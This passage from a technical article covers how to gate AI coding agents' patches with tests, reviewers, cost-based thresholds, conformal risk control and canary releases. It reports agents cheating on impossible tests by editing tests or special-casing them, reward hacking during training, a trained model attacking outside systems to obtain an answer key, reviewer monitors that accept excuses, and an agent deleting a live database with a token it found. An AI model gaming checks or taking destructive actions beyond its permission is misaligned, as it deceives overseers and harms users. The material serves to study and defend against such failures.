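| Change in conditions | Tasks with contradictory tests | Model | Improper passes before | Improper passes after |
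|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Several submissions instead of one | SWE-bench | Average of those tested | 33% | 38% |
| Option to stop and call a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Most real tasks are possible, so these rates do not show how often agents cheat in normal work. An agent may also take a test as a more exact statement of what the user wants, which is often sensible because many tests require details that the task description leaves out. Zhong and colleagues could not always tell whether an agent had misunderstood the task or was making an excuse. Either way, the gate would have accepted work that contradicted the request.

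Newer models still cheat on impossible coding problems. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of the company's own set of such problems, or 20 percent when prompted not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent, or 37.5 percent when prompted not to. These rates are not comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*, which uses different problems.

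Cheating can greatly distort a measurement of what a model can do. METR (2026) estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, for GPT-5.6 Sol to complete it in 50% of attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, though METR does not consider either figure reliable.

It is unclear whether the problem is shrinking. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, found in its own tests that newer models exploited weaknesses in the test setup far more than older ones, although OpenAI's models did not show the same increase. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91 to 82 percent under a stricter setup.

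### Models trained with test results as the reward

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and earns a reward when its work passes a check, often a set of tests. If a shortcut earns the same reward as a solution, training makes the model more likely to use the shortcut in future.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports how often the model tried during training to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. On a large family of coding tasks, such an attempt earned a reward in about 0.06 percent of episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. Attempts overall, rewarded or not, were far more common. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with its recent predecessors, Anthropic's classifier flagged between 20 and 28 percent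 of episodes for each model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Some of those attempts may have been harmless, since Anthropic notes that whether an attempt is a problem depends on the context.

Training on desktop computer tasks went less well. Anthropic found that about half of these training environments rewarded or allowed shortcuts, and it removed those environments from future training. On new tasks, Mythos 5.1 still took shortcuts about 15 percent of the time. Anthropic had checked the environments before training, but partly with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the shortcuts. A gate can fail for the same reason, so a team should retest its gate whenever it adopts a stronger model.

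Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew were exploitable. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, which the starting model never did. Yet the trained model seemed well behaved in evaluations with no obvious grader. This is an extreme case, which the researchers present as an example of training without serious efforts to avoid rewarding exploits. But it suggests that good behavior in ordinary use may not predict what a model does when a gate is checking its work.

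### The pressure a gate creates

When an agent's work can proceed only if tests pass, passing them becomes a goal in itself. The harness prompts the agent to pass the tests, returns each failure, and lets it try again. Some of these retries fix the code, but others make the tests pass without fixing it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patches, 425 passed and 285 of those were correct. Suppose the gate sends the failures back to the agent, which repairs 100 of the wrong patches and gets another 100 to pass without solving the problem. The pass rate rises from 42.5 to 62.5 percent, but the share of passing patches that are correct falls from 67 to 62 percent. A team that watches only the pass rate will think its agent has improved. It may then choose prompts and models by their pass rate, which makes patches that pass without solving the problem more common.

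In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a software library. Those that could run the tests passed them but left the library itself unused or missing, while those without access to the tests left it incomplete.

An agent that can only pass or keep trying has a stronger incentive to force a pass than one that can also hand the task to a person. That may be why the option to stop cut GPT-5's improper passes so sharply, though the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

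### Remedies and their limits

In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from the agents reduced improper passes to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. A team can let the agent work with one set of tests and keep a hidden set for the gate. The hidden set has to stay outside the sandbox, because models do look for such files. The gate should also limit resubmissions, since each rejection gives the agent information about the hidden tests.

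**Making the test files read-only** works best on models that mainly cheat by editing tests, as Claude Opus 4.1 did. It does not stop an agent from writing code that fits only the tests. Some tests also need to change, like the outdated one in the graph-database upgrade. The agent can propose such a change, but a person should approve it.

**Requiring a new test to fail on the old code** removes tests that would pass whatever the agent did. It would not remove the test that expects 21 cents, because the old code charged no tax and would fail that test. It also would not have helped much in the study by Charoosaei and colleagues. In 99.8 percent of the cases they could compare, the faulty behavior that the test protected had not existed before the change, so the test would presumably have failed on the old code.

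**Mutation testing**, which plants faults in code to see whether the tests fail, is good at exposing shallow tests. If disabling a working option leaves every test passing, no test checks what the option does. But in normal use, the planted faults are changes to the agent's own code, which may already be wrong. If one of these changes made the tax calculation round the total instead of each item, the 21-cent test would fail and count as having caught a fault, even though the change had corrected the code. The method also takes a lot of computing time because the tests have to run again for every fault.

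**A separate reviewer model should check the agent's work.** In *ImpossibleBench*, models that reviewed the agents' transcripts caught 86 to 89 percent of improper passes on contest problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks. They sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as compatibility with older versions. Those reviewers date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the faulty version of `make` got through more than 20 audits by agents running Claude Opus 4.8. An audit of the search tool `grep` reported a fault that did not exist, and the next audit had to reverse the repair. Asking the agent itself whether it cheated is even less reliable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

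The best evidence comes from checks the agent had no part in making, such as tests that existed before the task or real work like building the Linux kernel. The gate should record passes on the agent's own tests separately and not let a patch skip review because of them. Those tests can still help a reviewer, because they show in a few lines what the agent thought the task was. Someone who knows the shop's tax rule can check the figure of 21 cents by hand faster than they can read the code.

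## Setting the threshold for review

A gate needs a threshold, a level of confidence below which a patch goes to a person. The right level depends on how much work a review takes, how much damage a wrong patch does and how many wrong patches the reviewer catches. The team also needs to know how many wrong patches will get through at that level. They can estimate this from records of past work, but the estimate holds only while new work resembles the old.

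### The cost rule

The usual rule builds on Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, summarize Chow's best policy as declining whenever answering has the higher expected cost. For a coding agent, declining means sending the patch to a reviewer, who may miss errors. The rule then needs four quantities:

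- p, the probability that the patch is correct
- R, the cost of a review
- C, the cost of a wrong patch that goes through
- r, the share of wrong patches that the reviewer catches

If nobody reviews the patch, the expected cost is the chance that it is wrong times the damage it would do:

cost without review = (1 − p)C

With a review, the team pays R and still suffers from the errors that the reviewer misses:

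cost with review = R + (1 − p)(1 − r)C

Review is cheaper when R is less than r(1 − p)C, which gives the rule

review if p < 1 − R/(rC)

Suppose a review costs $20, a wrong patch costs $400 and the reviewer catches every error. A patch should then go to review if its probability of being correct is below 1 − 20/400 = 0.95. At 90 percent, the expected cost of skipping review is $40, so it is worth spending $20 to check the patch. At 98 percent, the expected cost is $8, so the patch should go through without review.

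Tests alone rarely justify that much confidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 patches, a patch that passed the tests was 67 percent likely to be correct. To raise that likelihood to 95 percent, the tests would have to accept only about 2 percent of wrong patches instead of 20 percent. The original SWE-bench Verified tests accepted an estimated 44 percent of the leading agent's wrong patches.

A weaker reviewer lowers the threshold. If the reviewer catches only half of the wrong patches, the threshold falls to 0.90, because each review prevents half as much damage. At a catch rate of 5 percent, it falls to zero and no review is worthwhile. The wrong patches are still as harmful as before, so a threshold that is low because the reviewer misses them is a reason to improve the reviews or the tests.

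### Assumptions behind the rule

The rule assumes that p is accurate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold for a reviewer who is always right, and prove that costs rise with any systematic error in p. If an agent overstates p by 20 percentage points, a threshold of 0.95 lets through patches that are only 75 percent likely to be correct. Such a patch costs $100 on average, five times as much as a review. Before using the rule, a team therefore has to check how often past patches with a given score were correct.

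Checking that the estimated probabilities are accurate matters most near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. With a threshold of 95 percent, it makes no difference to the review decision whether a patch is 97 or 99.9 percent likely to be correct.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never obstruct good work. In METR's study, maintainers did not accept 32 percent of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. Suppose a reviewer demands unnecessary changes to 32 percent of correct patches, at $100 each time. Review then pays only below a threshold of 0.88, even if the reviewer catches every error. For systems where the reviewer's answer replaces the machine's, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral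 Under Calibration and Shift* that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the machine on the same cases. In their study of river temperatures, the reviewer had to be right about 93 percent of the time.

The burden of a review isn't constant either, because a reviewer who takes on one more case delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay as part of the burden, so a busy team should reserve its reviews for riskier work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes that reviewers become less reliable as requests pile up. Under that assumption, a higher threshold brings more requests, which lowers the catch rate used to calculate the threshold. A team should estimate how many reviews a threshold will produce before adopting it.

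Finally, the rule uses the same catch rate for every patch, although a patch can be very likely to be wrong without being easy to correct. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Uncertainty to Action*, using automatic corrections instead of human ones. They took 1,864 agent runs, inserted a corrective message after each step in turn, and let the agent finish. Signals that detected failing runs better did not lead to larger improvements. On runs that would have succeeded anyway, a correction at a random step lowered the average score by as much as 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human reviewers may do less harm, but a team should still measure their catch rate on the kind of patch its gate sends them.

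The harness can weigh the cost of an error against the cost of an escalation in one line of code without mistakes, so there is little reason to leave that arithmetic to the agent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They estimated that the accuracy at which a model would escalate half of its cases ranged from 53 percent to more than 90, with no clear relation to the model's size. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini made the choice with the lower expected cost 65 percent of the time. That rose to 87 percent when the prompt stated the costs and the model reasoned for longer.

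### Error rate against automation rate

To compare thresholds, a team can sort past patches by score and calculate the error rate at each possible threshold. Plotting the error rate against the automation rate gives a risk–coverage curve, a term from research on selective prediction.

Suppose a team sorts 1,000 past patches by score into five groups of 200. From the highest-scoring group to the lowest, 1, 4, 15, 40 and 70 percent of the patches are wrong. The table shows the effect of letting more groups through without review, assuming that each review costs $20, each error that gets through costs $400, and the reviewer catches every error.

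| Automation rate | Wrong patches that go through | Error rate among patches that go through | Cost of reviews and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | $20,000 |
| 20% | 2 | 1% | $16,800 |
| 40% | 10 | 2.5% | $16,000 |
| 60% | 40 | 6.7% | $24,000 |
| 80% | 120 | 15% | $52,000 |
| 100% | 260 | 26% | $104,000 |

The cheapest setting lets 40 percent through without review. Letting 20 percent through costs $800 more, while letting 60 percent through costs $8,000 more. With costs like these, a team that is unsure of its curve should choose the stricter setting.

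A threshold of 0.95 is the minimum probability of being correct that a patch needs to skip review. Most of the accepted patches exceed it, so the error rate among them in the example is 2.5 percent rather than 5 percent. If the team instead allowed an overall error rate of 5 percent, it could accept another 100 patches from the third group without review. Those patches would contain about 15 errors, which would cost $6,000, whereas reviewing the patches would cost $2,000.

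Many teams can't assign a cost to an error. They can instead set a maximum error rate and automate as much as possible within it, or set an automation rate and minimize errors. Franc and colleagues prove that both goals lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's costs. The best policy accepts cases whose expected risk is below a threshold, and the goal affects only where that threshold falls.

### Fixed and percentile cut-offs

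A fixed cut-off accepts every patch above a certain score, while a percentile cut-off accepts a certain share of patches, such as the best 40 percent of each week's work. The percentile cut-off makes the reviewers' workload predictable, and it still works if a new model gives every patch a higher score. But it accepts the same share even when the whole batch is bad.

Suppose the agent spends a week on an unfamiliar part of the code, and only 100 of its 1,000 patches are at least 95 percent likely to be correct. A fixed cut-off at 0.95 lets those 100 through and sends 900 to reviewers. The percentile cut-off lets 400 through, including 300 that need review. In an unusually good week, the percentile cut-off would send many safe patches to reviewers.

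A fixed limit on the number of reviews creates a similar problem. Yu and colleagues show that if reviewers have time for only k cases, they should choose the k where review is expected to save the most, or fewer if the rest aren't worth reviewing. Under this policy, the remaining cases go ahead without review. That may be unavoidable for a daily forecast, but a patch can usually wait. When reviewers run out of time, a team can leave doubtful patches in the queue or drop them instead of lowering its standard.

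### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

A team can also choose its threshold directly from past patches that it knows to be right or wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that works even when the scores are badly calibrated. For a review gate, the team counts the bad passes at each possible threshold, meaning the wrong patches that would skip review. It then chooses the most lenient threshold that satisfies

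(bad passes + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where n is the number of past patches. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next patch is also a bad pass.

With 199 past patches and a limit of 5 percent, the number of bad passes plus one can be at most 10, so the threshold may produce at most nine bad passes, or about 4.5 percent of the 199. The probability that the next patch is wrong and skips review is then at most 5 percent. With fewer than 19 past patches, no threshold can satisfy this limit, and every patch must go to a person. A limit of 1 percent requires at least 99 past patches, and with exactly 99 there can be no bad passes.

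A gate that sends everything to a person would satisfy any limit. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which applies the method to agents that use tools, therefore finds the thresholds that meet the limit and then chooses the most useful one.

The labels need to be more reliable than the gate's own tests. If the team labels a patch correct because it passed those tests, faulty patches that pass won't count as bad passes, and the threshold will be too lenient. The labelled patches must also include some that would have skipped review, because only those can become bad passes.

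*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the past cases a team happens to collect and the new case. If many teams each used 199 patches of their own, their bad-pass rates would average at most 5 percent. But individual rates would typically fall between about 3.5 and 6.5 percent, and a little under half of the teams could exceed the limit. More data narrows the range. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on finding polyps in medical images, with 1,000 labelled images and a limit of 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the error rate averaged 9.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

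The limit is also a share of all patches, including those sent to a person. If the gate passes only 30 percent of patches, a bad-pass rate of 5 percent means that one in six accepted patches is wrong. *CRC-Router* (2026), which applies the method to medical findings, calls the equivalent rate the wrong-accept risk, the probability that the system accepts a finding and the finding is incorrect.

This is easy to confuse with the error rate among accepted cases. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) use the method to decide which actions an agent may take on a phone. Their formula counts harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, but they write that a 1 percent limit keeps harmful actions to 1 percent of those the agent takes on its own. If the gate allows half of the proposed actions, up to 2 percent of the actions taken could be harmful under that limit.

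Limiting the error rate among accepted patches is harder because the basic method needs a quantity that never rises as the gate gets stricter, such as the number of bad passes. The error rate among accepted patches can rise if a stricter gate removes mostly correct ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the basic method can then miss its limit by a wide margin. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable procedures, roughly meaning those where one more case would hardly change the result. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) calculates an upper bound on the error rate among accepted programs for each possible threshold. It judges correctness with automatically generated tests, so errors that those tests miss can still get through.

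### New models and new kinds of task

These guarantees require the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If someone shuffled the next patch in with the 199 past ones, nothing about the patches should help an observer pick it out.

A new model breaks this condition because it may make different mistakes, and the same score may mean something else, as with the stated confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. So does a new kind of task. If all 199 past patches fixed small bugs, they are weak evidence of how often a high score will be wrong on a database migration.

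Less obvious changes also void the guarantee. Li and colleagues chose a threshold so that their system would interrupt only a set share of successful runs, between 5 and 30 percent. They then retrained the model that produced the scores, and describe the resulting limit as calibrated but not guaranteed. Returning rejected patches to the agent for another try also voids the guarantee, because the agent may learn to pass the gate without fixing the fault. Several patches for one bug provide less evidence for setting the threshold than the same number of patches for different bugs. Feng and colleagues faced a similar problem with successive actions in one run, so they kept all the actions from each run in the same part when they divided their data.

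If the mix of tasks changes but nothing else does, a team can give more weight to past cases of the kinds that have become more common. Feng and colleagues do this for phone apps, by comparing how often each app appears in the past cases and in current use. But reweighting can't help with a kind of task that has no past cases. It also fails if the same score now goes with a different error rate.

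A gate's safest response to unfamiliar work is to send it to a person. Yu and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They added a check for days unlike those in the training data and applied the system to ten other river stations. The check flagged every case, so the system sent everything for review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers never made mistakes and had unlimited time. After switching models, a coding team may also have to review everything for a while, but those reviews will supply the labelled cases needed to set a new threshold.

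### Combining checks

Adding a second check helps if it catches errors that the first one misses. The chance that a wrong patch gets past both checks is

P(past both) = P(past the first) × P(past the second, given that it got past the first)

If the two checks fail independently, the last term is the second check's usual miss rate. In the example of 1,000 patches, 285 correct and 140 wrong patches pass the tests. Suppose the team then compares repeated attempts, and this second check performs as well as the one He and colleagues tested on contest problems, accepting 55 percent of correct patches and 6.4 percent of wrong ones. The table shows how the result depends on how many of the 140 wrong patches come from tasks the agent gets wrong the same way every time.

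| Wrong patches on which all attempts agree | Correct patches past both checks | Wrong patches past both checks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the usual 6.4% | 157 | 9 | 95% |
| A quarter, plus 6.4% of the rest | 157 | 42 | 79% |
| All | 157 | 140 | 53% |

In the last case, the second check rejects 45 percent of the correct patches and none of the wrong ones, so the share of correct patches among those that remain falls from 67 to 53 percent. If two checks miss the same wrong patches, a team that multiplies their separate error rates can therefore underestimate how many wrong patches get through. The team should label a sample of patches that passed both checks and measure the error rate directly.

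A useful second check should have different weaknesses from the first. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that comparing programs from different models exposed some confident errors that comparing programs from a single model missed. Li and colleagues combined 14 signals based on the probabilities a model assigns to text. No single group of signals was reliable on every benchmark, but the combination was never more than 1.2 points below the best version they tested. The combination detected failing runs with an AUROC of only about 0.73.

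A combination of signals that ranks errors better can still have a higher total cost. In the river study, Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a warm day cost 100 times as much as a review, so a prediction that the river was safe needed review if it had more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Combining six groups of signals raised the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.889. But Chow's rule, applied to the model's ordinary confidence, sent 31 percent of days to review instead of 44 percent, and its total cost was about a quarter lower. The researchers trained the combination on 1,195 past days, only about 8 percent of which had prediction errors. That is little data for estimating risks near 1 percent, and a coding team with a threshold of 0.95 or higher faces the same difficulty.

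### Google's repair study

In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds on bugs from Google's own code. The main experiment used 174 bugs that people had reported and developers had since fixed. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro made 20 attempts at each bug. An attempt counted as a success if its patch passed a reproduction test that neither the agent nor the gate had seen, and 11 percent of attempts succeeded.

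The first gate runs before the agent starts. A smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the bug report and predicts success or failure. The agent tries to fix the bug only if the model assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to the word "success". The prompt includes guidelines that the researchers wrote after studying 50 other bugs, such as checking whether the report identifies the faulty code and whether the fix is likely to be small.

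The second gate examines the finished patch. It first removes patches that fail to build, break tests directly connected to the changed files, or failed the agent's last test run. A model then reads the bug report and the original code and describes what a correct fix should do. Next, the model compares the patch with that description, looks at the agent's test results, and decides whether the patch fixes the bug. Patches it rejects score zero. For the rest, the score is based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer.

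The researchers tried three levels of strictness for the second gate. The most lenient accepts every patch the model judges correct, and the other two accept only patches with scores in the top 25 percent and top 10 percent, respectively.

| Gate | Bugs remaining | Success rate of one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Bug report only | 39 | 21% |
| Bug report, then the model's verdict | 33 | 29% |
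| Bug report, then the top 25% of scores | 25 | 35% |
| Bug report, then the top 10% of scores | 12 | 53% |

The 53 percent is a rough figure because it is based on only 12 bugs. The agent and models are also from 2025, and a newer agent would probably start from a higher success rate.

The gates discarded many good fixes. Without them, the agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts. The published rates imply that only about 17 of those 47 got past the first gate. On its own, the second gate showed a correct patch to a developer 54 percent of the time at the most lenient setting, 36 percent at the middle one and 16 percent at the strictest. At those settings, the share of bugs resolved in a single attempt fell by 2, 4 and 7 percentage points. The success rates alone don't show these losses, which may be acceptable if developers would otherwise ignore the tool.

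Most of the improvement came from a model's judgment. Building the patch and running the existing regression tests raised the success rate only from 11 to 14 percent. The second gate at its strictest setting, used without the first, raised it to 29 percent. Execution results affect the second gate mainly by removing patches. The score is the model's confidence in its own verdict, although the model has seen the test results.

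That judgment can be wrong in the same way as the agent. One bug report called for numbers to appear without decimals in a single situation, but the agent removed the decimals everywhere. The model's description of a correct fix also left out that limit, and the patch passed even at the strictest setting.

Cambronero and colleagues also tested the second gate on patches that had already passed a reproduction test. The patches were for 50 bugs found by tools that detect faults such as memory errors and data races. Manual inspection found that 50 percent of the passing patches were correct. The gate's strictest setting raised this to 62 percent, or 65 percent when the model read the full record of the agent's work instead of writing a description first. The gate did not help with data races, the largest group. The researchers suspect that the model accepted patches that stopped the race with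 a lock, even if the lock held up more of the program than a developer would allow. A simpler policy was to show developers four patches that passed the reproduction test. Across all 50 bugs, at least one of the four was correct 74 percent of the time, but developers had more to read.

Google's gate drops doubtful patches and sends the best ones to developers, who review everything that reaches them, whereas an escalation gate lets the best patches through without review and sends the doubtful ones to people. A success rate of 53 percent is good enough to justify a developer's attention, but far below the 95 percent at which a patch could skip review in the earlier example.

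### Two cut-offs and three outcomes

A gate with two cut-offs can accept patches that score above the upper one, drop those that score below the lower one, and send the rest to a person. Chow's rule has the same form when there are only two possible answers. The classifier gives one answer when that answer's probability is high, gives the other when it is low, and declines to answer when it is in between.

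The upper cut-off is the one from the cost rule. The lower one also depends on V, the value lost when the gate drops a correct patch. Dropping a patch has an expected cost of pV, so review is better than dropping when

R + (1 − p)(1 − r)C < pV

which gives a lower cut-off of

p = (R + (1 − r)C) / (V + (1 − r)C)

If a review costs $20, the reviewer makes no mistakes and a correct patch is worth $100, the lower cut-off is 0.20. Without a gate, Google's agent had a success rate of 11 percent, so reviewing patches with that chance of success would lose money. At 21 percent, review would barely cover its cost.

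| Wrong patches that the reviewer catches | Drop if p is below | Let through if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.90 |

A weaker reviewer narrows the middle range, mostly by raising the lower cut-off, because it becomes riskier to send the reviewer patches that are probably wrong. In the earlier example, patches that passed the tests were 67 percent likely to be correct. A team should send such patches to a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors, but would do better to drop them if the reviewer catches only half. Expensive reviews also narrow the range. With a perfect reviewer, the two cut-offs meet when a review costs $80, and above that price no patch is worth reviewing.

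After a patch is dropped, the agent can try again or a developer can take over the task. In *CORA*, a second model examines every action the gate stops, then recommends asking the user, reconsidering or giving up, so only some of the doubtful cases interrupt a person.

Adding a third outcome to "accept" and "reject" helps little if the gate rarely uses it. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), AI reviewers read an issue, a patch and evidence from the agent's run, and answered "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". On patches by GPT-5.4, they gave a definite answer in 89 percent of cases, and a third of those answers were wrong. They caught 76 percent of the defective patches but also rejected 66 percent of the correct ones, so many of the rejections should have gone to a person instead of being dropped automatically. The paper presents this setup as a stress test, not as a reviewer ready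 for use.

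## Likely error, likely harm and evidence from after release

The examples in the previous section used a cost of $400 for every wrong patch, but real patches differ widely in the damage they can do. A patch with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss has an expected cost of $10,000, while one with a 20 percent chance of causing a $500 loss has an expected cost of $100. A gate based only on confidence could send the second patch to a person and let the first one through, even though the first patch's expected cost is 100 times higher.

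Under the cost rule, if a review costs $20 and the reviewer catches every error, the $500 patch can skip review once it is 96 percent likely to be correct. The $1,000,000 patch would have to be 99.998 percent likely to be correct, which allows one error in 50,000. None of the signals described so far gives nearly that much confidence. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate was that low, a team would have to check about 150,000 patches and find no errors. For work this dangerous, the team needs either a person's approval or a way to make errors less damaging.

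Rough estimates of harm are usually good enough, because faults differ so much in how much harm they could do. A team can ask how many people a fault would affect, how soon someone would notice it and whether anyone could undo it. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes how the company sorts its code into tiers by risk and requires strict human approval for some entire codebases. The tier should depend on what the patch touches. If it depended on the agent's description of its own work, the agent could avoid review by calling a patch harmless.

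Expected cost can also mislead. A 1 percent chance of losing $1,000,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10,000, but a company with $500,000 in the bank would survive losing $10,000 and might not survive losing $1,000,000.

### What a sandbox leaves out

Suppose a company asks an agent for a script that permanently deletes customer accounts closed more than two years ago. The test database has 500 accounts, of which 40 meet the rule. The script deletes exactly those 40 and passes every test, and four further attempts at the task give the same result. The script could still do great damage in the live system, for several reasons:

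- **Real data.** Accounts imported from an older system have no closing date, and the script reads the blank as January 1, 1970. It therefore deletes customers who never left.
- **Load.** Deleting three million records in one operation locks the table, and nobody can log in until it finishes.
- **Permissions.** The sandbox credentials reach only the test database, while the live ones also reach the backups.
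- **Irreversible effects.** The team can reset the sandbox from a snapshot. In the live system, the deletion spreads to other services within minutes, and there may be no copy left to restore.

The team can reduce the first three risks by testing on a masked copy of the live data, at realistic volume and with the same access settings. Krentsel and colleagues call any remaining difference between the test environment and the live system the "model gap", which even a proof cannot rule out. A test environment can also go out of date, for example when a driver update leaves too little memory for a program that used to fit. Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for tightly bounded problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a team can check its arithmetic on all of them.

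Atlassian, which makes project-management software, had a similar accident in April 2022 that didn't involve AI. Its staff meant to delete an old app from customers' sites, but the script contained the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. The deletion command accepted both kinds and gave no warning. In 23 minutes, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. According to TechRadar, the script could either mark data for deletion, leaving it recoverable, or erase it permanently. By April 14, about 55 percent of the affected customers had regained access.

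The colleagues who reviewed the script concentrated on which command it called and how, and did not check what the identifiers referred to. A sandbox test with the right identifiers would also have passed, since the fault was in the list of identifiers. A dry run on the live system, which reports what a script would delete without deleting it, would have given better evidence. A reviewer who expected to see apps would probably have noticed 883 whole sites in its output.

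### An agent that deleted a live database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and customer records for car-rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database, and the agent deleted it using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

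PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds, although he had given the agent explicit safety rules. Some rental businesses could not find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events. The token could access everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion made directly through its API took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data and now delays all deletions by 48 hours.

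A gate on finished patches could not have prevented this, because the agent did the damage with a command it ran while working on the task. Checks on single actions, which the next section covers, protect against this more directly. But the harm also depended on choices unrelated to the agent's reliability. The same bad guess would have been only a nuisance if the token had been limited to the staging environment, or if the delay that already applied in the dashboard had also applied to the command.

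### Releasing to a few users first

Since a sandbox can't reproduce everything, some evidence has to come from the live system. In a canary release, a small share of users receives the new version first, and the team compares error rates and response times for those users with everyone else's. If a measurement crosses a set limit, automatic rollback restores the previous version without waiting for a person. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that, before a canary release, the team replay recorded requests and then run a shadow deployment, in which the new version receives a copy of live traffic but users never see its answers.

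| Source of evidence | What it can detect | Usual delay | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Crashes, slow responses and changed answers on live requests | Minutes to hours | Effects of saving data or sending messages |
| Canary release with automatic rollback | Faults that shift a measurement the team tracks | Minutes to days | Rare faults, and wrong results that raise no error |
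| Revert, a patch that undoes an earlier one | Faults that someone notices and traces to the patch | Hours to weeks | Faults that developers repair with a further patch |
| Incident record | Serious harm to users | Hours to months | Small faults, and harm that nobody connects to the patch |

A small canary release limits the damage from a bad patch but provides less evidence of the fault. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, one in 1,000 normally fails, and a patch makes one more in 10,000 fail. A canary that receives 1 percent of the traffic would have about 100 ordinary failures a day and ten extra ones. The ordinary count typically varies by about ten through chance alone, so the fault wouldn't stand out on the first day. It would take about nine days for the extra failures to reach three times the chance variation. If the patch instead crashed one request in ten, the fault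 would be obvious within a minute.

A canary release can catch a fault only if the team also measures something the fault affects. The invoice code that charged 21 cents of tax instead of 22 would pass any canary that tracked only errors and speed.

A canary release limits the harm a faulty patch can do, so a patch can skip review at a lower confidence that it is correct. Suppose a faulty patch would do $10,000 of damage if it reached every user, and the canary catches 80 percent of such faults at negligible cost. The expected damage from a faulty patch falls to $2,000. If review still costs $20 and the reviewer is still perfect, the confidence needed to skip review drops from 99.8 to 99 percent.

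None of this works for irreversible damage. Running the deletion script on 1 percent of accounts first would permanently destroy some customers' data, and the first complaint might arrive months later. Rollback restores the old code but not the data that the new code has overwritten, and it can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again.

A soft delete hides data for a set period before erasing it, so the deletion can be reversed during that time. After its outage, Atlassian (2022) listed soft deletes across all its systems first among its remedies, along with staged rollout and a tested rollback plan. The period has to be longer than people take to notice a loss. Forty-eight hours is long enough to notice a missing reservation system, but not missing tax records that customers open once a year.

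### Track record as a signal

Reverts and incidents can also help a team decide whether later patches from the same agent need review. They are imperfect labels because some reverts are precautionary, and when several patches go live together it can be hard to tell which one caused a problem. The AI Incident Database includes conflicting accounts of an Amazon Web Services outage in December 2025. Anonymous employees blamed the company's coding agent, Kiro, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both may have contributed, since an agent needs access to do this kind of damage.

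For rare harms, a clean record is weak evidence. Suppose an agent causes an incident once in every 1,000 patches and releases ten patches a day. Over 60 days it releases 600, and the chance that none of them causes an incident is

0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

More than half of such agents would therefore have no incidents on record. If the team let one of them release 2,000 patches a day because of that record, it should expect two incidents a day.

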